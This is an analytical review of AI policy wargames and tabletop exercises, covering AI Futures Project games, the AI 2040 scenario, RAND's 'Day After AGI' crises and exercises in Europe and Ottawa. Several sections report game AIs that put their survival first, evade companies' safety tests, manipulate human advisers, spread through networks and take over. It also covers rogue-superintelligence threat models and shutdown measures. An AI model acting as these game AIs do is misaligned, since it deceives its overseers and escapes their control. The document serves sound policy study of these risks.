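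The players ran out of time before finishing these games. Kokotajlo thinks either side could have won, though he leans towards the AI winning. The AI was the smartest actor in the world but had little computing power and needed human allies, while the consortium had nearly all the computing power but had to coordinate many nervous members. These would have been the most informative games to continue, because they stopped just before the first real test of the slowdown agreement.

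### What the AI players did

Adler played an AI that put its own survival first but did not aim to harm anyone. He knew that no human can play a superintelligence, and expected his plans to be worse than a real one's. A game may therefore make a misaligned AI look easier to beat than it would be. A facilitator can compensate by letting the AI succeed at things the player can't explain, but then the result depends on how powerful the facilitator expects such an AI to be.

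In one game that Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours, misaligned AIs deliberately slowed the research on their successors. They hadn't worked out how to make a more capable AI share their aims, so a successor was as dangerous to them as it was to people. Meanwhile, the human players kept demanding faster progress.

The AIs' reasoning makes sense as long as alignment is too hard for them as well. An AI that could solve alignment would have no reason to wait, and one that expected a competitor's AI to go ahead anyway would face the same pressure to race as the companies do. It would be unwise to count on AIs to slow down voluntarily, but the game raised the possibility that a misaligned AI might choose to, which is easy to overlook.

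In another game, the AIs at several companies told everyone who would listen that they probably couldn't align the next generation of AIs, and recommended a pause. The company heads overruled them for fear of falling behind. This was a single game, but the facilitators of Intelligence Rising also saw players who knew about the danger go ahead because a rival might.

### Which government has to want the deal

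"Plan A" is the project's name for a slowdown that the United States and China agree on and verify. One player took part in two games that differed mainly in which government was cautious. In the first, which resembled Plan A, the US government was far more competent and far more worried about AI than the player expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

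In the second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality. China considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. It never got the pause it wanted, and the AIs won easily.

The results make sense given what each government expects to happen without a deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that racing would leave the United States with 80% of the world's power and China with 20%, unless the AIs take over, in which case neither gets anything. A deal would split the power evenly and remove the risk of a takeover. If the United States puts that risk at 5%, it can expect 76% of the power from racing (80% × 0.95) and only 50% from the deal, so it refuses. If it puts the risk at 50%, it can expect only 40% from racing, so it accepts. The two options are equal at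 a risk of 37.5%. China can expect at most 20% from racing, so it accepts the even split however large it thinks the risk is.

With these figures, the outcome depends entirely on how dangerous the American government thinks the race is. China could offer better terms, but an American government that puts the risk at 5% would demand more than 76% of the power. That is close to the American dominance that China was trying to prevent in this game.

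In the game, even if China took more care over safety than the Americans and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it would still have nothing to offer a leader who didn't care about the risk of a takeover. It couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly by pushing hard for a deal early, and he wanted to replay the game to see whether that would work. The player pointed out that the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to act.

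This player tried each version only once, and the AI's goals changed along with the governments, because the AI player draws new goals for every game. In Optimal China, the AI was very persuasive and sought power within some ethical limits, and the companies' safety tests failed to catch its misalignment. By the middle of the game, everyone with any influence had AI advisers, and the AIs exploited every conflict between humans. The player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive. With a different AI, the humans might have survived without a pause.

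The bargaining argument doesn't depend on these details, but it assumes that China knows it is losing. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side, and that they won't want a deal while they believe this and aren't very worried about losing control of AI. He still thinks the United States is less likely than China to want one, because a government in the lead will tend to think things are going fine.

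### When a deal was not enough

The ten or so games that began with an informal agreement went much better on average than the standard ones. Players in the standard games almost never reached such an agreement in time, and here the organisers supplied it, so the results bear on how much an agreement helps but not on how to reach one. The players still had to work out the details and decide whether to go through with it.

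Some of these games failed anyway. In one, the two governments restricted how much computing power anyone could use for AI, but they couldn't see what people used it for. They kept tightening the limit because they had only this crude tool. Few people could work with advanced AIs, and the AIs couldn't do alignment research themselves, so after a couple of years the world was not much safer. Then a new American administration lifted the restrictions, AI advanced very quickly to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice.

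In another game, the researchers did solve alignment, but the US President used the AIs to become a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Europe, other powers and many Americans tried to stop them, apparently without much success.

Kokotajlo concludes from the first kind of failure that a slowdown needs openness about research. He may be inclined to read the games this way, because he argued for complete openness when he and his co-authors were working on their policy plan, while others thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. The change of president seems to have mattered at least as much. American elections often undid earlier agreements in Intelligence Rising too. Neither set of games shows what would have happened if the same administration had stayed in office.

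### Testing a policy by writing a story

The project also tests proposals with written scenarios. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, Turner and Kokotajlo (2025) ask anyone with a proposal to describe a plausible future in which it makes the world better. After each event, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Someone who proposes a treaty, for instance, has to explain why a country that could gain by breaking it would keep it.

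They applied the method to their own plan, in which the United States and China would agree on a pause before either had an AI that could program better than any human. When they wrote the plan as a story, they noticed that neither country would trust the agreement without some way to check the other's data centres, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. So they added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it. This also changed what they thought governments should do now, because the research has to start years before anyone signs an agreement.

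Kokotajlo has since traced the problem further back, to chip smuggling. If China doesn't know where all the chips in its own country are, it can't prove that it has no secret project, and the Americans have no reason to take its word for it, even if both governments want a deal. He therefore thinks the US should either enforce its export controls on chips properly or repeal them, because weak enforcement encourages smuggling.

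The method can also show that a policy misses the main danger. Turner and Kokotajlo test the idea of making AI companies legally liable for harm in *AI 2027*, at the point where OpenBrain has an AI it can't be sure is aligned and a Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of the AI if it continues and will lose its lead if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit does little about either problem. Turner and Kokotajlo accept that liability might still help in a future where misuse is the main worry, or as part of a larger package.

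Turner and Kokotajlo treat the method as a minimum standard. A proposal that fails it needs more work, but one that passes could still be a bad idea. A more basic weakness of written scenarios is that one writer decides what everybody does. A writer who wants the treaty to survive may give the other country a government that keeps its promises, without noticing that this favors the treaty. Games are better here because somebody else plays the other government and may look for ways to cheat. But a written scenario can follow a policy over 15 years, which a game that lasts an afternoon can't do.

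### The policy scenario

In July 2026, the project published *AI 2040*, its largest application of the method. Its authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. There were six of them, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains that the main assumption is that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them. The story, much like the Plan A games, is about what a wise American government could achieve, and leaves open whether the country will get one. The authors put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5 to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of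 total catastrophe.

The story relies on the same bargaining logic as the games. China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The two governments track down 98.5% of AI chips, by the authors' estimate, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. AI companies have to publish their research. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses at AI that matches the best human experts and uses it to work on alignment. The authors also wrote shorter stories about other plans. When negotiations with China fail in those stories, it is because the United States won't let China check whether the Americans are complying.

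In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson warns that if the deal collapses after some years, the race that follows will be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. Plan A's authors had anticipated this. By then the world would have far more computing power, so they want each side to be able to destroy the other's new data centres. The chips could be made to stop working unless the rival country keeps sending a code. Alternatively, the United States could build its new centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without a major war.

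Optimal China suggests that destroying data centres could move a conflict to Taiwan's chip factories. When missiles destroyed data centres in that game, the factories became even more important, because each month of production was now a larger share of the world's computing power.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, finds plenty of detail about monitoring and destroying computing power, but hardly any about how the two governments would make decisions together. Kokotajlo would now change the order of events so that the United States regulates its own companies before asking China to do the same. He thinks China would take an American offer more seriously if the Americans had already made some sacrifices. He came to this view mostly because of feedback from readers.

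The written scenario gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10% chance of winning, and the authors conclude that it wouldn't be worth starting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might sign the deal and cheat anyway, since the deal would slow the Americans whether or not the secret project succeeded. But in the three or four games that stopped after a global shutdown, at least one of the two powers was running a secret project. The players may have misjudged their chances, or they may have cared about something other than winning, such as insurance against the other side's cheating. Either way, an agreement that relied on governments seeing that cheating isn't worthwhile wouldn't have prevented it in those games.

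## What did players choose in RAND's "Day After AGI" crises?

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, everyone usually plays the US government, whereas the AI Futures Project's games also have people playing China, the AI companies and the AI. Each RAND exercise starts just after a crisis has begun, and the players have two hours to work out what to tell the President.

The players meet as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of the main departments and agencies prepare advice on national security. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that RAND puts this committee in a crisis because they expect the US government to make much of its AGI policy in response to particular incidents. The effects of AGI could be very large but are hard to foresee. Officials can still prepare if they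 know roughly what they will need, so the exercises are meant to identify the questions they would have to answer, the capabilities they would want, and the plans, or "playbooks", to write beforehand.

### How the meeting works

A run needs 10 to 16 people, who don't have to prepare. RAND chooses them for their careers and knowledge and gives each a seat on the committee. Each player represents a department's interests but doesn't have to imitate the person who holds the job. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting.

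In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee, using fictional intelligence reports and public news. The players ask questions, discuss what the United States should try to achieve, and go through courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared. In the second turn, set some time later, the expert brings fresh news, usually bad, and the committee discusses what to do now. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they think of their first response. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what people could have done to prevent it or limit the damage.

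RAND writes both turns in advance, so a committee that wanted to confront China in the first turn gets the same news in the second as one that wanted to call Beijing. This makes groups easier to compare, because they all respond to the same events, whereas two games of Intelligence Rising can soon have little in common. The drawback is that players never see their recommendations succeed or fail.

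The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Players have to assume there are no new laws or defences unless the briefing mentions them. When they complain that the government lacks some capability, they are talking about the real government, as far as they know it.

RAND developed the method long before it worked on AGI. It used "The Day After ..." exercises first to study nuclear proliferation and then to study attacks on information systems, as *Strategic Information Warfare* recounts. In the latter, senior national security figures and people from the telecommunications and information industries worked through a fictional crisis. RAND used the discussions to define the problem and hoped to help the country agree on a strategy. The AGI exercises have a similar purpose.

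### Hundreds of runs

Rich Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, reported in October 2025 that the team had done 52 runs over the previous year, using nine scenarios. Players had spent more than 1,400 hours on them, which comes to 13 or 14 players per two-hour run. RAND now says it has done hundreds of runs.

RAND has published after-action reports on only some of them. The reports on the scenarios below also cover 52 runs, but the match with Girven's figure is a coincidence, because some of these runs took place after October 2025.

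| Scenario | Runs | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion AGI programme, and a US company says it has reached AGI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A deadly cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | China suddenly takes the lead in AI hacking |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus made with AI escapes and causes a pandemic |
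| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 in total | Advanced AI disrupts the economy and society |

RAND has also used the method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, as Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario. The committee first hears from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says its AI has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

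The players had to judge whether these claims were believable. China's schedule might have been unrealistic, and the American company had an obvious reason to impress the people it was asking for help. Players wanted the government to understand the most advanced AI, at home and abroad, well enough to judge such claims itself. They also wanted the government to have an established way to work with AI companies before one asked for help.

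Players also debated what was holding the companies back. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they saw opportunities to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Sharing such data would be risky, because rivals often stole models in Intelligence Rising, and a model trained on classified data would be more valuable to a thief.

The players disagreed most about what would happen if China reached AGI first. Some thought the first country to get there would have a lasting advantage. These players were more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but could destabilize relations with China, especially in a crisis. They also wanted the government to act aggressively, which would mean bypassing its usual procedures.

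Players also differed on how much weight to give safety. Those who stressed the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. They may also have seen advanced AI as dangerous, but thought losing to China was worse or more likely.

A player can believe both that AGI would give its first owner lasting power and that it might escape everyone's control. That player's choice then depends on how likely an AI takeover seems, as the American government's did in the AI Futures Project's Plan A and Optimal China games.

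The definition of AGI affected what players recommended, because it changed how much time they thought they had. Smith and colleagues mention two common definitions. Some people define AGI as an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, while others emphasise how quickly the AI could become superhuman. If the American company has the first kind of system, the committee may have months to work out a policy. If the system is about to become superhuman, the committee may have to decide the same week. Two officials who define AGI differently could therefore agree on all the facts about the company's AI and still disagree about how urgent the situation is.

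Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an advantage from AGI would last. This is reasonable, but such an assessment would be much less reliable than a check of the company's claims. Experts can test a model if the company gives them access, but whether a lead will last depends on how soon others copy or steal the technology, what the leader does with it, and whether a rival attacks first, as the runner-up did in quite a few games of Intelligence Rising. A committee might well not reach a conclusion before the President needed an answer.

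RAND's summary doesn't give the number of players who held each view or of committees that leaned towards racing. The link between beliefs and choices makes sense, but the beliefs may not have come first. An official's existing distrust of China might make the argument for a lasting advantage more convincing. Organisers could test whether beliefs affect choices by telling some committees that the advantage will last and others that it won't. Robot Insurgency comes a little closer to such an experiment, because it withholds an important fact until the second turn.

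### Robot Insurgency

The committee meets after a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

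In all four runs, the players tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the answer would determine how they should treat China. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war, and the United States would need to respond forcefully and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the two countries would have to work together quickly to lock down their networks before it spread further. Players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

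Players also worried about further attacks. If they couldn't tell whether more were coming, they would favour more aggressive responses and put more effort into prevention, even if it caused disruption. This could be dangerous in a real crisis, because the less the government knew about the attack, the more forcefully it might act, possibly against a country that had nothing to do with it.

Players in every run therefore suggested that the government invest in ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

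Once the players knew a rogue AI was behind the attack, cooperation with China became much less controversial. Players in all four runs called international cooperation vital and said it should include China. They wished the two governments had set up a back channel on rogue AI before the crisis, so both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

In Two Moonshots, players had argued about whether an understanding with China was worth the downsides. In that scenario, though, the danger from AI was still a matter of opinion, whereas the Robot Insurgency briefing presented it as fact. Kokotajlo similarly saw governments in his games sometimes reverse course completely after a visible disaster. The change can't be attributed to the briefing alone, because the crisis had also become much bigger by the second turn. Smith and colleagues pool the four discussions, so readers can't follow a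 single committee from its first recommendation to its second.

Cooperation was also easy to recommend because nobody played China. A Chinese player might have refused, blamed the Americans for building the AI, or asked for something in return. While recommending cooperation, the American players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

### Unplugging the machines

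In every run of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down infected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from the attack, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. The government would have to work with the companies that make, sell and operate the machines, some of which are abroad. For infrastructure, players relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, but they wanted more detail about what was most at risk and how to disconnect it safely.

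Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since a compromised machine might not respond to a command sent over the network. In two runs that included backcasting, players discussed what such switches would mean for security and civil rights. Hackers could exploit a switch that lets the government turn off cars and robots nationwide, and a government could abuse it.

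Players in all four runs also wanted to fight back against the AI, but they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. The more drastic measures could damage systems that people need to survive. Players asked for estimates of how emergency measures would affect society and the economy, and in every run they wanted backups for critical infrastructure, such as finance, food and health care.

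All four committees recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society. Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, which is a serious problem for the other groups' plans. Running the same scenario a second or third time can bring out points like this.

In two groups, players disagreed about what the public should do. Some thought the threat might be so large that civilians should help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes could make the damage worse and destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. Neither group settled the question, though both agreed that the government would need a plan for talking to the public.

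In every run, at least some players thought the country would need AI to defend against attacks by AI, and they wanted plans for developing such defences quickly. That would be hard to do while isolating data centres, since the researchers developing the defences would presumably need some of them. Players also wanted rules of engagement for a rogue AI and a better understanding of what might motivate it, partly so that they could communicate with it.

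Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it does in the second turn, and concluded that the United States had to prepare beforehand. But RAND decided how far the AI would spread. The researchers deliberately emphasised loss of control because the risk could be very large, even though its form is unclear. The runs can show how people reason when told that this has happened, but they are not evidence of how likely it is. Some of the research funding came from donors known for supporting work on AI risk, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says donors have no influence on its findings.

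### Who was in the room

The four committees in Robot Insurgency had members with very different backgrounds. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of them took part in the same run, which had no analysts. In another run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only one had worked in government.

Anything that came up in all four runs therefore came up among both senior officials and junior analysts, which makes it less likely that one profession's habits explain the agreement. The disagreements are harder to interpret because Smith and colleagues don't break the discussion down by type of player. Readers can't tell, for example, whether former officials were quicker to blame China than the analysts were.

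RAND's way of inviting officials may also have affected the players' choices. The team started with offices that work on AI policy, then added agencies that AGI might affect, people other invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. The real committee would include busy people who had never thought about the subject.

### Viral Uplift

The danger in both Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency comes through computer networks, but in Viral Uplift it is biological. Someone accidentally releases a virus generated with AI, causing a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

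As in the other scenarios, players' recommendations depended on how they understood the threat. One question was whether AI is a "force multiplier" that worsens existing biological threats or a "game changer" that creates a new kind of threat. Another was whether the government should restrict AI models or focus on the people and states most likely to misuse them.

If AI mainly helps people who already have laboratories and training, the intelligence services might be able to watch most of them. If it lets many more people make a dangerous virus, there will be too many to watch, and restricting the models becomes more attractive. But restrictions can also slow medical research and hurt companies, and players discussed this tradeoff too.

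They also had to consider when a biological threat would justify escalation and what might deter other countries from developing such weapons. The accident makes deterrence harder to apply, because a threat of retaliation that may discourage a deliberate attack does little to prevent a laboratory mistake.

The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also proposed monitoring the spread of AI-enabled weapons and doing more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Early warning would help whether a virus came from nature, a laboratory or an enemy, so people who disagreed about AI could still agree on it, as with the no-regret responses in Robot Insurgency.

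According to a summary of the findings by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a website that covers think-tank reports, containing advanced AI capabilities looked infeasible, and players consistently prioritized resilience. They wanted more medical countermeasures, partnerships between government and companies, and ways to detect threats. The scenario probably encouraged this preference. The virus is already spreading when the crisis starts, and others are already trying to get the same technology, so stricter controls on AI models would come too late for this pandemic. A committee that met a year earlier might have given such controls more weight.

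### Economic crises

RAND's largest published set of runs deals with deep economic disruption caused by advanced AI and has little to do with weapons or rogue AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by participants from government, business and civil society.

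In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could very quickly put whole categories of workers out of a job, and that existing safety nets might not cope. The report concludes more broadly that economic and social disruption could outpace every tool the government now has to respond to it. The players were considering a period in which the economy might become unstable while people lost faith in institutions and control over the technology weakened.

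Many groups warned about jobs, so the warning probably didn't come from one unusual discussion. It isn't a forecast, though, because every group received a scenario in which AI was disrupting the economy. The players' views on what was missing are more useful. For a virus or a cyberattack, they could at least name the kind of agency that should respond, even if they considered it unprepared. Unemployment benefits and retraining programmes exist too, but most are designed for people who lose their jobs a few at a time and can find similar work elsewhere.

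The government also has less direct control in an economic crisis, because private companies decide whom to replace with AI and how fast. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) examines what business and civil society could do to reduce the risks from very advanced AI, including where government action falls short. Its conclusions draw on observations from five RAND-designed exercises, interviews and a review of earlier research.

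### What players kept asking for

Players in Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift all wanted the government to find out faster what was going on. In Two Moonshots, they wanted to check claims about AGI. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted to trace the attack, capture copies of the AI and study them. In Viral Uplift, they wanted to detect outbreaks and see who else was acquiring the technology. These tasks require different experts, but in all three scenarios officials had to make decisions with many lives at stake, using information they couldn't check.

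Players also often asked for a closer working relationship with companies. In Two Moonshots, the AI company had the knowledge the committee needed. In Robot Insurgency, many players noted that most AI experts work in the private sector, and the owners of the affected networks held the data on what the AI was doing. Some players wanted the government to build its own team for analysing AI, while others preferred an arrangement for calling in the companies' experts at short notice. The companies' experts would probably know more about the newest models, but they would be less independent than a government team and might be reluctant to conclude that their own employer's AI was responsible.

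Players also wanted officials to have plans ready for shutting down systems, contacting other governments and informing the public, because a crisis that unfolds in a week leaves no time to negotiate them. Girven lists the ability to act on a compressed schedule as a common theme in Two Moonshots, too.

Players agreed much more about preparations than about policy. They disagreed on whether to race China, restrict AI models or involve civilians in a defence against machines. Better information would be useful to both sides of these arguments, because someone who wants to race needs to know how far ahead China is, and someone who wants a deal needs to know whether China is keeping it.

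The agreement on preparations is still weaker evidence than it may seem, because the exercises are designed to bring out such requests. Note-takers record the capabilities and playbooks that players mention or that the discussion implies. Players don't have a budget, so they can ask for backup systems, new laboratories and a back channel to Beijing without giving anything up. They might have dropped some of these requests if they had been limited to two actions per turn, as governments are in Intelligence Rising.

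### How much the reports count

Girven calls the runs "a growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI. RAND has a dedicated note-taker in the room, and analysts who observed the runs go through the notes afterwards. In this respect its records are better than those of Intelligence Rising, whose facilitators relied largely on memory.

Even so, the published numbers are limited. Smith and colleagues often say whether a subject came up in one, two or all four runs of Robot Insurgency, but within a run they use words such as "some", "many" and "multiple" instead of counting the players who held a view. Their finding that at least some players in every run wanted AI for cyber defence could mean four people out of 50 or nearly everyone. In the summary of Two Moonshots, players "often" advocated investment, and in the summary of Viral Uplift, recommendations "consistently"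 depended on a few key judgements.

A subject can also come up in every run because the scenario makes it unavoidable. The first turn of Robot Insurgency leaves out who carried out the attack, and RAND invites the players to discuss the question, so we would expect every committee to talk about it. The back channel to China is more informative because the players had to think of a remedy themselves, unless the staff's prepared options had already suggested one.

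RAND made small changes to the scenario and the prepared options between the four runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible for collecting ideas, but with only four runs, it is harder to tell whether two committees differed because of their members or because of these changes.

Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view. They planned to wait for more runs of a scenario before judging which policies are best, and to compare results across scenarios. They also proposed new versions of Robot Insurgency in which the committee already has some of what earlier players asked for, such as a way to trace the attack quickly or better-protected infrastructure. If those committees still argued about China for an hour, faster tracing would look less valuable than the earlier players believed. RAND does not appear to have published such a comparison yet.

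## What did exercises for other governments and for campaigners find?

In RAND's American exercises, the leading AI companies are in the players' own country, and in Two Moonshots one of them asks the government for help. Most countries have no leading AI company. Organisers have held a few exercises for officials from such countries, and one for campaigners, who have even less influence over AI.

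### A crisis in three European cabinets

RAND Europe held one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Its partners were Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as Cabinet members and worked through a two-turn "Day After" crisis.

In the crisis Shamir and colleagues describe, criminals are using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the first turn, the Cabinet can at least pressure the developer. In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears, which anyone can download and run. It is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards. Criminals can switch to it, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer does much to stop the attacks.

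The officials had to decide whether this was a national crisis. Cyberattacks happen every day, and it isn't obvious how many more there must be before a Cabinet should step in. Players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, and they wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. To take an invented example, a government could decide that the Cabinet meets whenever cyberattacks close ten hospitals in a day. A threshold based on damage would be quicker to apply than one based on AI's role in the attacks, which investigators would first have to establish.

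The players also had to decide what to do about the developer. Acting against it meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee a company it had funded, and harming what the government considered a strategic asset. European plans to fund homegrown AI companies may reduce dependence on foreign firms, but they also give governments a reason to be lenient with their own companies.

The Cabinet could not reliably assess FlowGPT's risks and depended on what the developer chose to share. Players therefore wanted the government to have its own experts to evaluate models and to receive regular information from developers. The scenario makes the request for experts almost inevitable, and evaluating models is also the UK AI Security Institute's main job. The players' more interesting idea was to use public funding and procurement as leverage to get the information, which makes sense because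 a government can write a duty to report into a contract before it pays.

Proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to FlowGPT to simulating attacks on vulnerable systems. Restrictions on FlowGPT lose much of their value once the open-weight model appears, but knowing which hospitals or power stations are weak helps against any attacker. National agencies in the exercise had no overview of these weaknesses and couldn't tell which systems to protect first, so players asked for systematic reviews of cyber defences. They also thought specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations was more useful than a general warning or silence.

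Officials debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a few trusted allies or more broadly, possibly even with adversaries. Sharing it broadly would warn more potential victims, but it could reveal how much a government knows and how it found out. Players agreed that they needed other countries' help and that negotiations were too slow once the crisis had started. They wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

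These issues dominated all three sessions, which is some evidence that the gaps are not limited to one country, although the three governments are close allies and all faced the same fictional crisis. The resulting priorities combine the three countries, so they are a better guide to what officials felt they lacked than to what a German, Dutch or French Cabinet would do.

### Five futures in Ottawa

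While the European officials responded to one crisis, Canadian officials considered five futures at a full-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and Cabinet, hosted the workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They discussed each future without opposing teams, so the workshop was not a wargame.

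According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organisers chose the futures from 30 combinations of answers to three questions: how capable AI will be in 2030 (five possible answers), whether people will be able to control it (two), and whether many developers, a few or only one will be at the frontier (three). They chose mostly extreme combinations, because these are the hardest to handle and governments tend to neglect them. They left out a world in which AI stays at the level of AGI, since many copies of an AGI working in parallel would probably soon produce superintelligence.

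| Future | AI in 2030 | Who controls it | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than today's | Many companies in many countries | Criminals and terrorists misuse it |
| Precarious Precipice | Beats people at many tasks, but is not yet AGI | Many companies and states, mostly reliably | Misuse, accidents, and people gradually losing their say in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Two or more rival owners | War between the owners |
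| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | One owner | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Superintelligence | Nobody | Human extinction |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unlikely that anyone could control a superintelligence by 2030. They included Hypercompetition and Hyperpower anyway, because some companies and policymakers hope for such a future.

Participants discussed two versions of Hypercompetition, one with companies in control and one with the American and Chinese governments in control. They also discussed Hyperpower twice, first with the United States as the sole owner and then with China. The published record includes their remarks but no scores. In some of the remarks, participants said quite clearly what they feared.

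In the discussion of Chinese control, nobody named a benefit, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They thought China's values were too different from the West's, and several saw the United States as an ally whose values Canada shares. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some suggested it would be pragmatic to hope to be on good terms with the United States.

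Participants still saw dangers in American control. They expected one company's chief executive to ultimately control the superintelligence, so an alliance between governments might not protect Canada much. Several thought the main risk was nuclear war, because an adversary might attack before the gap in power grew too large, as runners-up sometimes did in Intelligence Rising. Others worried that there would be a military coup, or that the owner would pretend to destroy the superintelligence under an agreement and continue in secret.

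Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that even citizens of established democracies might be safer if an international organisation controlled the most powerful AI, because ordinary checks and balances might fail against a leader who controlled both a superintelligence and the army. The organisation's members would include rival military powers, each able to retaliate if another tried to seize the AI for itself. The proposal would need unusually deep cooperation between these rivals, and the Ottawa exercise did not test whether China or the United States would accept it, since nobody played either country.

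One participant said that the riskiest futures were those in which the fewest actors had superintelligence. Such concentration does raise the risk of tyranny, but its effect on the risk of loss of control is less clear, because each additional developer adds a chance of failure, as in Intelligence Rising.

Participants discussing a rogue superintelligence expected it to act much faster than officials could decide. They considered electromagnetic pulses and a popular revolt against machines, but accepted that either could cause mass starvation. They thought it was most important to prevent such an AI through international agreements. Some suggested that less capable AI systems could monitor an agreement, so that monitoring wouldn't depend on cooperation between hostile states.

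### Actions for every future

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort possible policies into two lists. One contains "no regrets" actions, which would probably be useful in several or all of the futures. Governments could defend computer systems against cyberattacks, monitor AI incidents, protect whistleblowers, and limit access to tools for making biological material. They could also discuss the largest risks with rival powers and store important knowledge where it would survive an internet shutdown.

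"Necessary bets" are meant to prevent the worst outcome of a particular future. For Hypercompetition, governments would prepare an agreement that could enforce a moratorium on superintelligence. For a rogue superintelligence, they would prepare kill switches and ways to keep the country running without computers. For the Precarious Precipice, they would prepare new ways of distributing income in case of extreme unemployment.

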